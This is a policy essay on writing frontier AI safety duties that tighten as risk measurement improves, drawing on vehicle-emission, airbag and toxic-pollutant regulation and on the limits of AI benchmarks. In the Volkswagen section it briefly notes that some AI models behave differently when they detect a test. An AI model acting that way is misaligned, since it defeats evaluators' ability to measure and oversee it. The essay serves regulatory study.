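# Designing frontier AI obligations that tighten as risk measurement matures

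## Three ways to write a safety obligation, and why measurement decides between them

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The European Union and several American states now impose safety duties on the companies that develop these models. Whoever drafts such a duty must choose whether it requires a company to achieve a result, follow a process, or take a specific measure. The choice depends heavily on measurement, because a regulator can enforce a result only if someone can tell whether the company achieved it. Researchers can so far measure the risks of frontier AI only in part, though their methods are improving. Lawmakers therefore have to choose obligations now and decide how those obligations will tighten later. Regulators of cars, air pollutants, drinking water, nuclear reactors, offshore oil and buildings have faced versions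 of the same problem.

Suppose a model could help someone attack a power grid by finding flaws in the software that runs substations and writing code to exploit them. A legislature could write the developer's duty in three ways.

A prescriptive rule specifies the safety measures a developer must take. For example, it might require developers to install a filter before release that blocks requests for help with attacks on grid control software, and to run a specified set of 500 test attacks against it. An inspector can check compliance quickly. But the filter still satisfies the rule after attackers have learned to disguise their requests, and a developer with a better idea gets no credit for it.

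An outcome-based rule sets a required result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require the developer to keep the chance that its model contributes to a major blackout below 1 in 10,000 per year. The developer could filter requests, vet customers or train the model without the relevant knowledge. However, there is no way to measure that probability.

A process-based rule requires the developer to analyse its own risks, plan controls and follow the plan. Here the developer would study how the model could assist an attack on a grid, write down a safeguard for each route, operate the safeguards, revise them when the model or the attackers change, and open its records to an auditor. A company can start complying the day the law takes effect. However, the rule doesn't specify how safe the model must be, and an auditor may struggle to tell whether a plan is good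 or merely long.

### Planning, acting and output

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out when each form fits. They start from the stages of any organisation's work: it plans, it acts, and its actions have outputs, which include harm to outsiders as well as products. Process-based rules intervene at the planning stage, prescriptive rules at the acting stage and outcome-based rules at the output stage. (Their label for a prescriptive rule is "technology-based", a phrase that has a different meaning in pollution law, where it describes a limit derived from what the best existing controls achieve. The pollution lawyers' meaning is the one used from here on.)

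Coglianese and Lazer point out that any of the three forms would work if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. Government could write an endlessly detailed prescription and amend it with every invention, or tax each harm at exactly its social cost. Because these activities do cost money, the choice depends on what a regulator can find out cheaply.

The choice between the three depends partly on the cost of measuring outputs and partly on how similar firms are. Where measurement is cheap, outcome-based rules are viable and generally more cost-effective than prescription, because each firm can choose its own cheapest way to comply. The measurement can be indirect. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. Where firms run similar operations and their technology changes slowly, the regulator can find a good remedy once and prescribe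 it for everyone. Process-based rules have their strongest case where outputs are expensive to measure and firms differ, because each firm then knows far more about its own hazards than the regulator does.

Knowing about a hazard does not give a firm a reason to spend money on it. Coglianese and Lazer say process rules bring benefits only if the regulator can get firms to take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out. The Massachusetts law they describe required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but not to follow them. They also present the framework as a set of tendencies, and good management may sometimes work better than the available technology even in a uniform industry.

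More than twenty years later, Coglianese and Crum (2025) applied the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI tools differ too much and change too fast for fixed design rules, and that the harmful outputs are too numerous and ill-defined for an outsider to monitor. They propose relying mainly on process rules and adding narrow prescriptions where a remedy is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis-line details to a user who asks about self-harm.

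Their case covers all of AI, from film recommendations to driverless cars, and half of it is weaker for frontier models. Few companies train these models, and they use broadly similar methods, so the industry is fairly uniform at any one moment but not stable over time. A prescriptive rule could suit every frontier developer in the year it is adopted and be obsolete two years later, which is as much a reason to give such rules short lives as to avoid them. The other half of the case, that outputs are hard to measure, applies in full to frontier models.

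### Narrow and broad duties

"Outcome-based" covers two different kinds of rule. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore oil, separates them with a grid. A rule can require a means or an end, and it can target one contributor to a problem ("micro" in the report's terms) or the whole problem ("macro"). In the table below, the first example in each cell comes from the report and the second applies the same type of rule to the power-grid hazard.

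| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Install a particular type of valve. / Install a specified filter. | Show that all occupants can leave a building within a set time. / Keep the model's success rate on a standard set of simulated grid attacks below a limit. |
| Broad | Establish and carry out a safety management programme. / Analyse how the model could assist an attack, and plan against it. | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. / Keep the yearly chance of an AI-assisted blackout below 1 in 10,000. |

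A limit on simulated attacks and a limit on blackouts are both outcome-based, but an inspector can verify only the limit on simulated attacks. Laws mostly pursue broad goals through general duties or through liability after the event. The National Academies committee said these may not be enough for catastrophes, because firms may not believe that an accident will happen to them, and bankruptcy limits what they would pay if it did.

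Process-based rules belong in the broad-means cell, although practitioners often call them "performance-based". Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who both worked on the report, stressed this in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). Process rules do not require a firm to show that it has reduced the risk of a major accident, which would be hard to show anyway when such accidents are rare. The grid mainly provides terms for classifying rules, rather than findings about them. The National Academies committee observed in its *Summary Assessment* that real regimes often mix the types, and that systematic research on which type works where is lacking.

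Any of these duties can also be vague or exact. For example, "manage your risks responsibly" and a forty-page audit manual are both process-based. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrast the principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they are harder to enforce and leave developers less sure of what is required. Schuett and colleagues would start frontier AI law closer to principles and make it more specific over time, and they expect the right level of detail to differ between requirements.

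### Four tests of a measure

A risk measure is mature to the extent that it is valid, repeatable, hard to game and able to predict real harm. A car's stopping distance does well on all four, and Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted braking system should meet the same test as any other brakes. They expect performance tests to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models.

A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Validity depends partly on coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, distinguishes tests that cover their whole subject from tests that cover only the part that is easy to measure.

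A set of simulated grid attacks that tested code-writing but left out reconnaissance would fail on coverage. Another check is whether tests of the same thing agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method, ranked 53 models. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, correlated more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. A law that set a minimum BBQ score might therefore mostly reward better reasoning.

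A measure is repeatable if competent testers get the same result twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI models' performance depends heavily on the examples and the wording of the prompt, which makes repeatability difficult to achieve. Repeatability is not enough on its own. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, argues against relying on scores alone because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure.

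A measure resists gaming if a firm cannot improve its score without reducing the risk. A legal penalty gives firms a reason to game the measure. An AI model's score can also improve by accident, without any reduction in risk, when test questions get into its training data and it has in effect been trained on the answers.

The last test is whether a better score predicts less harm in the world. For most AI safety scores, nobody knows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. That drop doesn't necessarily mean users' exposure to harm has halved, because no one has calibrated the scale against what happens to users. Calibration requires harmful events to compare the scores with, and for catastrophes there are almost none.

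### Why counting fails for rare catastrophes

Suppose that a system causes a catastrophe in any given year with probability $p$, and that the years are independent. The chance of $n$ clean years in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$, the top of the range in which the risk plausibly lies, is the value at which so long a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

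In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the $3/n$ rule to surgeons reporting zero deaths from new operations. The rule works well for $n$ above 30. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 event-free trials put the rate below 1 in 10, 299 below 1 in 100, and 2,995 below 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, showing a yearly rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 event-free system-years. Ten models in continuous service would take 3,000 years to accumulate that many. A single catastrophe would raise the total needed to about 47,000 system-years.

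Even dividing by ten is generous, because it assumes the ten models are alike and independent. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlements that applies the same formula to habitat-years, warns that pooling the records of unlike designs or linked facilities does not give the stated bound. Both problems apply to frontier models, because each version differs from the last and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's.

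Counting requests instead of years does not solve this problem for AI, even though a popular model answers billions of requests. A billion requests without a catastrophe bound the rate at 3 per billion. If the model handles a billion requests a year, that still allows an average of three catastrophes a year. Counting in years gives the same answer, since one year without a catastrophe rules out only yearly probabilities above 95%.

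Aircraft engineers met this obstacle decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also tried extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. For the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that mattered would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

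Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the problem after two decades of faster computers. Engineers could by then simulate far more testing, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks its output were correct. They recommend stating every safety claim as both a failure rate and a degree of confidence in that rate. On that view, a statute that requires a failure rate "below 1 in 10,000" is incomplete unless it also sets the confidence required.

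The statute would also have to specify whether it means the upper bound or the best estimate. After one year without an incident, the upper bound is 95%, which nobody would take as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet occurred, cautions that a deliberately pessimistic bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions, and recommends also using whatever else is known about the risk.

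For rare catastrophes, then, an outcome-based rule has to rely on a model or a proxy. Aviation guidance uses a model: it sets a target of around one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and engineers support the figure with analysis because flying a billion hours to check it is impractical. Such a model splits the disaster into steps that are common enough to test. Suppose an attacker must get past two safeguards. If each safeguard holds in all 299 of its trials, the tester can put its failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000 per attempt from fewer than 600 trials, though with confidence somewhat below 95%, since either bound may be wrong. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If one trick defeats both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100, and *R-BED* uses that cautious figure unless someone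 has demonstrated independence. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when real attackers adapt.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the harm, such as a success rate on simulated attacks or a count of near misses. The National Academies committee thought near-miss data was useful for monitoring how a regime performs, but warned that the link between near misses and major accidents may be too weak to support an enforceable limit.

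### Obligations that tighten

A ratchet is a built-in mechanism that tightens an obligation and makes loosening it harder. It needs something to drive the tightening, which may be a scheduled review, a formula that recalculates the limit, or a statutory default (a consequence written into law that takes effect if the regulator misses a deadline). It also needs something to prevent weakening, usually an anti-backsliding clause, which forbids a revised standard from being weaker than the old one.

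A regulator can base the limit on what firms already do or on what the public needs. A technology-based standard uses what firms already do. The regulator would measure how often each developer's safeguards stop simulated grid attacks, then require every developer to match the best result. This limit is feasible because at least one developer already meets it, and it tightens whenever the leading developer improves and the regulator recalculates. It may still be too lax, because even the best available safeguards may be poor.

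A technology-forcing standard sets a limit that no available technology can yet meet and a deadline for meeting it. For example, a law might require that by 2030 safeguards stop 9,999 of every 10,000 simulated attacks. If nobody can meet the limit by the deadline, the regulator must either keep products off the market or grant more time.

A technology-based standard needs a measure that ranks developers correctly. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks disagree, so the choice of benchmark could decide which developer counts as best. A technology-forcing standard needs a measure that will still mean the same thing at the deadline, after firms have spent years trying to improve their scores on it. An anti-backsliding clause makes flaws in the measure more serious under either standard. If simulated attacks turn out to predict nothing about real ones, the clause will still keep the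 limit in place unless its drafters provided a way to replace the measure.

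## Vehicle rules: standards set ahead of the technology

In 1970 the United States Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which the historian Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls probably the most famous technology-forcing law in the country's history. The act required carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants: carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form smog. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed, and by the 1976 model year, 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars emitted.

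This meant limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. According to a table in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a car with no emission controls emitted 8.7, 87 and 3.5 grams per mile, respectively.

Earlier law had required only limits that existing technology could meet, and emission control had made little progress. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court ruling on the new limits, recounts this history. A cabinet secretary testified in 1967 that emission control had "tended to meander along" until regulation pushed it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay it. Congress therefore set the required result and the deadline, and let the companies choose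 the device.

It also allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded the same year, to suspend the 1975 limits for one year on four conditions. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, and the companies had to have tried in good faith to meet the limits and to show that the technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences also must not have found that the technology was available.

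### Forecasting a technology in court

Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus refused in May, and the companies sued. The main issue in the case was what counts as evidence about a technology still in development.

EPA had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles over which the law required a car to comply. EPA filled the gap with a formula:

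$$E_{50{,}000} = E_{4{,}000} \times D$$

Here $E_{4{,}000}$ is what a car emits after 4,000 miles, when its engine has settled, and $D$ is a deterioration factor for the wear that follows. For Ford's hydrocarbons, EPA calculated an average $D$ of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car emitting 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would end the test at 0.24 under EPA's factor, within the limit of 0.41, but at 0.75 under the Academy's.

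General Motors had hardly tested the type of catalyst EPA favoured. EPA therefore started with the exhaust emissions of a General Motors car without a converter and calculated how much a converter would have removed, using results mostly from Fords. The judges observed that the whole forecast was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. EPA also gave no margin of error, although the Academy put the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20–30%.

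In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit agreed with EPA that "available" could include technology still under development. But the companies had produced test results, so EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. It had not done so, and the court sent the decision back.

This ruling rested on a judgement about which mistake would be worse. An EPA official had argued for refusing the delay, because the agency could relax the limits later if they proved impossible to meet but could hardly withdraw a delay once companies had relied on it. The court thought that wrongly refusing the delay would do more harm. The Academy expected a year's delay to add little pollution, since 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. But a last-minute relaxation would penalise whichever company had made the most progress. Ford seemed to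 be ahead, and would have tooled up to build cleaner cars that drove worse, only to see its rivals excused. And no one believed that EPA would shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended.

The court concluded that a limited "safety valve" makes a strict deadline easier to enforce. That reasoning is persuasive for car exhaust, where one more year of emissions adds a little to a large total. It is weaker where wrongly granting a year's delay could allow a catastrophe.

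Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not with how the court reached it. He doubted that judges could assess statistical extrapolations from engine tests, and would have required EPA to open its method to challenge before deciding.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year extension but attached interim limits. Cars sold in most of the country could emit 1.5 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide. In California, where about a tenth of new cars were sold, the limits were 0.9 and 9.0, low enough to require a catalytic converter on every passenger car. Ruckelshaus feared parts shortages and assembly defects if the whole industry switched at once. The split gave every manufacturer a year to practice mass-producing cars with converters, for California and for part of its sales elsewhere, before every model had to have one.

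The suspension procedure also helped EPA find out what carmakers could do. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case created an information vacuum by forbidding carmakers to share their research on emission controls. When companies applied for more time, EPA held hearings between 1972 and 1975 on whether to suspend the limits, and it subpoenaed test data from companies that had not applied.

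### What slipped

The first catalytic converters appeared on 1975 cars. A converter passes exhaust over a metal surface that turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol fouls the metal, so EPA also had to make refiners supply unleaded fuel.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control than hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide because they form at high combustion temperatures, and engineers had been raising temperatures to burn hydrocarbons more completely. A converter that treated all three pollutants needed oxygen sensors and an on-board computer. According to EPA's *Milestones in Mobile Source Air Pollution Control and Regulations*, these systems appeared in most new cars in 1981.

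Congress postponed the limits in 1974, and in March 1975 EPA granted another year for 1977 models. Time's *The Catalyst Backfires* put the cost of compliance at a further $445 per car, but EPA Administrator Russell Train said the main reason for the delay was concern that catalytic converters produced sulfuric acid. A White House fact sheet (1975) discussed this concern. That June the White House was considering several schedules for 1977–81 cars, some of which would have allowed more than three times the statutory hydrocarbon limit.

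In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two limits to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, according to *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, an EPA chronology. Some senators had wanted a nitrogen oxide limit of 2.0. A speaker in the Congressional Record warned that 2.0 would cause a million extra attacks of respiratory disease in children even in 2000, and that 1.0 would nearly halve the harm.

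The final dates come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards*.

| Pollutant | Limit from the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Model year first required | Model year in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, phased in to 1996 | 18 years |

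The law therefore missed all its deadlines but still made cars much cleaner. By 1981 a new car could emit about 95% less hydrocarbons, 96% less carbon monoxide and 71% less nitrogen oxides than an uncontrolled one. Johnson thinks the companies probably would not have tackled emissions without regulation. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) report in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that their earlier work on patents also suggested that regulation drove invention. Neither source can show what would have happened under a slower schedule, which might have produced the same converters with fewer emergency postponements.

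### Why the laboratory test mattered

The 1973 dispute was about a forecast. There was much less controversy over how to tell whether a finished car met the limit, because the Act had told EPA to publish a test procedure along with the limits. In the test, a technician runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, collects diluted exhaust and calculates the grams of each pollutant per mile. Vinsel, whose work Johnson cites, describes a performance standard as a criterion paired with a protocol for testing it.

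The protocol let a catalyst supplier test its product against the same number Ford used, and let EPA compare cars from a dozen companies. It also gave engineers a fixed target for years of work, which regulators of toxic air pollutants under the same Act largely lacked.

A limit in grams per mile means little unless the test procedure is also specified. In 1972 the federal limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide became stricter even though the numbers rose, from 2.2 to 3.4 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and from 23 to 39 for carbon monoxide. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, this was because EPA had introduced a more demanding test. EPA changed the procedure again for 1975, and under that test the same limits corresponded to 3.0 and 28 grams per mile.

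An anti-backsliding clause that compared only the old and new numbers would have blocked both the 1972 limits and the better test. The clause has to compare stringency, which requires running both tests on the same products and converting one scale to the other.

### The dummy with an unspecified neck

A second federal agency tried to force technology on the same companies at the same time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part and in practice were mostly airbags. Only 20–30% of people wore lap belts, and hardly any also wore a shoulder harness. In 1970 the agency ordered passive protection for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. A car would comply if the forces on a test dummy stayed below set injury limits when the car hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour.

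The carmakers challenged the rule in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit accepted that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist, but it rejected the test dummy because the safety statute required standards in objective terms. The court took this to mean that identical tests must give identical results, and that those results must come from instruments rather than opinion.

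NHTSA took its dummy specification from an engineering society's guide. The guide allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and allowed large differences in how the chest gave way and how the head was built. Two dummies could therefore meet the specification but record different injuries in the same crash. NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete and promised not to penalise a company if a difference between dummies explained a failed test, but the judges thought this left compliance to the agency's discretion.

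Because the dummy did not give repeatable results, the court did not rule on the companies' other complaint, that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly. The next year, in a case brought by Ford, the Sixth Circuit repeated that the agency had to specify the test device objectively before it could enforce the rule.

Judge William Miller dissented in part. He read "objective" as "measurable" and thought the agency could issue the standard first and perfect the test device later, with the industry's help. He feared that the majority had postponed the airbag indefinitely.

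The faulty measure accounts for months of the long delay that followed, and politics and litigation for most of the rest. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had then become its main focus, and it published a full specification in August 1973, eight months after the court's ruling. But in June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) was still proposing to extend the existing standard, which made passive protection only one of three options. Congress did not pass a law requiring airbags until 1991.

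The ruling unintentionally caused some of the political opposition because it left in place an alternative, the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers of 1974 models hated the device, and Congress banned it that year over the objections of safety advocates who thought it might save ten thousand lives annually.

### From rules to recalls

Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was feasible, but companies could sue before anyone had tried to comply, so no such evidence existed. Over roughly the same period, the agency won a series of cases on recalls, in which it only had to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a handful of times.

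So the agency shifted its effort to recalls, overseeing those of about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 and more than 39 million in 1976–80. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped making rules. When rulemaking revived around 2000, the new rules mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting, such as electronic stability control, so they attracted few lawsuits.

Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable for airbags may have led to deaths. They also doubt that recalls made up for this, since a 2008 federal survey attributed only 2.4% of crashes to vehicle failure. Their account has critics. Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls did not survive empirical scrutiny, and an econometric study estimated that recalling a model cut its accidents by about 10% on average. Even if that estimate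 is right, recalls can correct only faults that have already appeared, so they would not have put airbags in cars designed without them.

Researchers explain in different ways why EPA's limits produced converters by 1975 while NHTSA's rule produced so few airbags. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the way agencies implement such policies strongly affects whether new technology spreads. Their earlier work stressed credibility, because EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, whereas NHTSA could move its own deadlines. Lee and colleagues reply that this explanation treats the technologies as black boxes, and that airbags and converters may have differed in how much joint development they needed from carmakers and suppliers. Both factors could have mattered, and the dummy ruling suggests the test procedure as a third, since EPA's procedure never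 had the same problem.

### California's quota for electric cars

A deadline can be unrealistic even when measurement is good. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which then meant battery-electric cars. These vehicles had to make up 2% of the cars each company offered in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003.

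Compliance with this rule was about as easy to check as it could be for a technology-forcing standard. Cars with no exhaust need no exhaust test, so an inspector only had to count them. The rule was difficult to meet because of the battery. In the early 1970s, catalysts already worked in prototypes, and one test car had met the limits three years ahead of the deadline. Electric cars also existed in 1990, but their batteries were expensive and gave them a short range, and it was uncertain when that would change.

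In 1996, after a panel of battery experts advised that better batteries would not be ready in time, the board dropped the quotas for 1998–2002 and kept only the 10% quota for 2003. In return, the companies agreed to put up to 3,750 battery cars on the road as a demonstration and to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country from 2001. The board later weakened the 2003 quota by giving credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Electric cars did not pass a tenth of new sales in California until the early 2020s.

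The mandate still put money into battery research and led to the national agreement on cleaner petrol cars. According to EPA's chronology, those cars reached New England in the 1999 model year and the rest of the country in 2001. The board had set its dates eight to thirteen years ahead, but it also reviewed progress, including progress on batteries, every two years. It kept the quotas after the 1992 and 1994 reviews. Because the quotas depended only on the calendar, the board had to decide at each review whether to keep them. If the schedule had been tied to battery cost or range, companies would have known in advance what result would move the dates.

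### Volkswagen and the test on the road

The laboratory test had a weakness that became a scandal only decades later. Every car drove the same speeds in the same order, on rollers, so software could detect the test. Johnson shows that emission limits had helped make cars computer-controlled, because clean combustion needed sensors and electronic control. The same computer could switch off the emission controls when the car was not being tested.

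In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published tests of three diesel cars driven on American roads with portable analysers on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. One car mostly stayed near the limit for nitrogen oxides. The other two, both Volkswagens, exceeded it by 5 to 35 times, depending on the car and the route, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

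California's regulator pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. The company recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator tested them again and found that the problem remained. In September 2015, while EPA and California were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels, Volkswagen admitted the deception. Its software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a laboratory test, the car ran its full emission controls, and otherwise it cut them back. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and about 11 million worldwide. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test.

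Laboratory tests were repeatable, which let regulators force new technology but also made cheating easy. Regulators who moved the test onto the road made it harder to detect and closer to real use. They also lost some precision, because traffic, weather and driving style change from one trip to the next, and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones.

### Paying for measurement error in milligrams

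Europe had the larger problem, because about half its new cars were diesels. From 2014 the European Union limited new diesel models to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in laboratory tests. That year the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that 15 modern diesels emitted, on average, about seven times the limit on the road. Much of this gap arose because the laboratory cycle was gentle and manufacturers had tuned their cars to it, which required no cheating software.

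The European Commission, the Union's executive, had been preparing a road test since 2011. It set the limit for that test as a multiple of the laboratory limit, called the conformity factor:

$$L_{\text{road}} = 80 \times (1 + m + t)$$

The term $m$ allows for the error of portable instruments, and $t$ gives the industry time to redesign its cars. The multiple was 2.1 in the first stage. The Commission then estimated instrument error at 0.5, which leaves 0.6 for $t$. The stages work out as follows in milligrams per kilometre.

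| In force for new models / all new cars | Multiple | Road limit | Part for instrument error | Part for industry's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 / 2019 | 2.1 | 168 | 40 | 48 |
| 2020 / 2021 | 1.43 | 114.4 | 34.4 | 0 |
| 2023 / 2024 | 1.10 | 88 | 8 | 0 |

The road limit fell by 80 milligrams, 48 from the end of the industry's grace period and 32 from lower estimates of instrument error. The rules required the Commission to review the error allowance every year. The Commission had planned a second-stage multiple of 1.5 but cut it to 1.43 before the stage began. Better instruments and procedures later justified lowering it to 1.10.

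This is the clearest case among vehicle rules of an obligation that tightened because measurement improved. It was possible because the Commission kept the two allowances separate. If it had published only "2.1", nobody could have said how much to lower that figure when analysers improved.

The formula also gives manufacturers the benefit of the remaining doubt. Instruments can err in either direction, but the whole allowance is added to the limit, so a car that truly emits 88 milligrams can pass. A more cautious regulator could subtract the error instead and require a reading below 72, so that a car that passed would almost certainly meet the limit of 80. With the 0.43 allowance, the required reading would have been about 46. Manufacturers would then have had a strong reason to pay for better instruments, because each improvement would have loosened the limit they had to meet, whereas under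 the European rule each improvement tightened it.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the first multiples in court. In December 2018 the General Court of the European Union ruled for the cities. It held that the Commission, which had power only to fill in details, had in effect changed the 80-milligram limit set in a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The court gave the Commission a year to replace the multiples. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the cities had no standing to sue, so the multiples survived without a decision on whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The original law could have avoided the dispute by specifying who may set the allowance for error, on what evidence and within what range.

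### American standards in 2026

The United States kept tightening its limits on the original pollutants. The federal limit on nitrogen oxides was 3.1 grams per mile in 1975. Rules that EPA phased in from 2004 to 2007 cut it by about 98%, to a fleet average of 0.07 grams per mile. EPA has since adopted stricter limits.

In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the power to regulate them, and in 2010 it set the first national greenhouse gas limits for cars. In February 2026 it withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, arguing that the Clean Air Act had never authorised them. It left the limits on smog-forming pollutants and carbon monoxide in place.

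In 2025, Congress had already cancelled the federal permission for several of California's stricter vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars in 2035. It had also reduced the fines for missing fuel-economy standards to zero. Opponents have challenged both EPA's repeal and the cancellation of California's permission in court.

*Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw, 2019) had expected the Act to be more resilient. It credited the Act's long life to statutory deadlines, citizens' right to sue and the division of power between Washington and the states, and predicted that these would probably keep the Act moving forward under a hostile administration. It recommended giving the expert agency as much discretion as possible, because Congress was gridlocked and the agency could adapt rules to new information.

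The reversals show the drawback of that advice. Congress wrote the 1970 cuts into the statute, so weakening them took a public vote, and even then senators bargained over a specific number. The greenhouse gas limits rested on an agency's finding, which a later administration withdrew. California's separate authority, which had led to stricter national standards since the 1960s, depended on federal permission that Congress could cancel by simple majority.

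The older limits may also have lasted because the industry had long ago absorbed the cost of meeting them. Every petrol car has a catalytic converter, and a company would save little by redesigning its engines to do without one. Greenhouse gas limits would have required heavy new investment each year, so companies and their allies had more to gain from repealing them.

Measurement does not explain the difference, because carbon dioxide per mile follows almost directly from the fuel a car burns and is easier to measure than nitrogen oxides. An anti-backsliding clause covering greenhouse gases would have given opponents of the repeal a more direct ground for their lawsuits, although it could not have bound Congress.

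## Toxic air pollutants: best available controls first, risk limits later

Section 112 of the 1970 Clean Air Act covered hazardous air pollutants, substances such as asbestos and benzene that can kill or cause serious illness. It required EPA to list these pollutants and limit how much of them factories could emit. According to the D.C. Circuit (2008), the limits had to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". This was a broad outcome-based duty because Congress set the health goal and EPA had to work out which emissions would achieve it.

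In twenty years EPA regulated only seven pollutants: asbestos, benzene, beryllium, inorganic arsenic, mercury, radionuclides and vinyl chloride. In 1990 Congress rewrote the section to require limits based on the best existing controls first, and limits based on risk about eight years later. This is the closest precedent for an AI obligation that starts with what firms can already do and adds risk limits once someone can estimate the risk.

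### Carcinogens with no safe dose

Some poisons do no harm below a certain dose, so a regulator can set the limit well under that dose. But by the mid-1980s, every pollutant that EPA had listed or planned to list, except mercury, was a carcinogen with no known safe dose. Taken literally, the required "ample margin of safety" then meant zero emissions for these pollutants, which could close whole industries.

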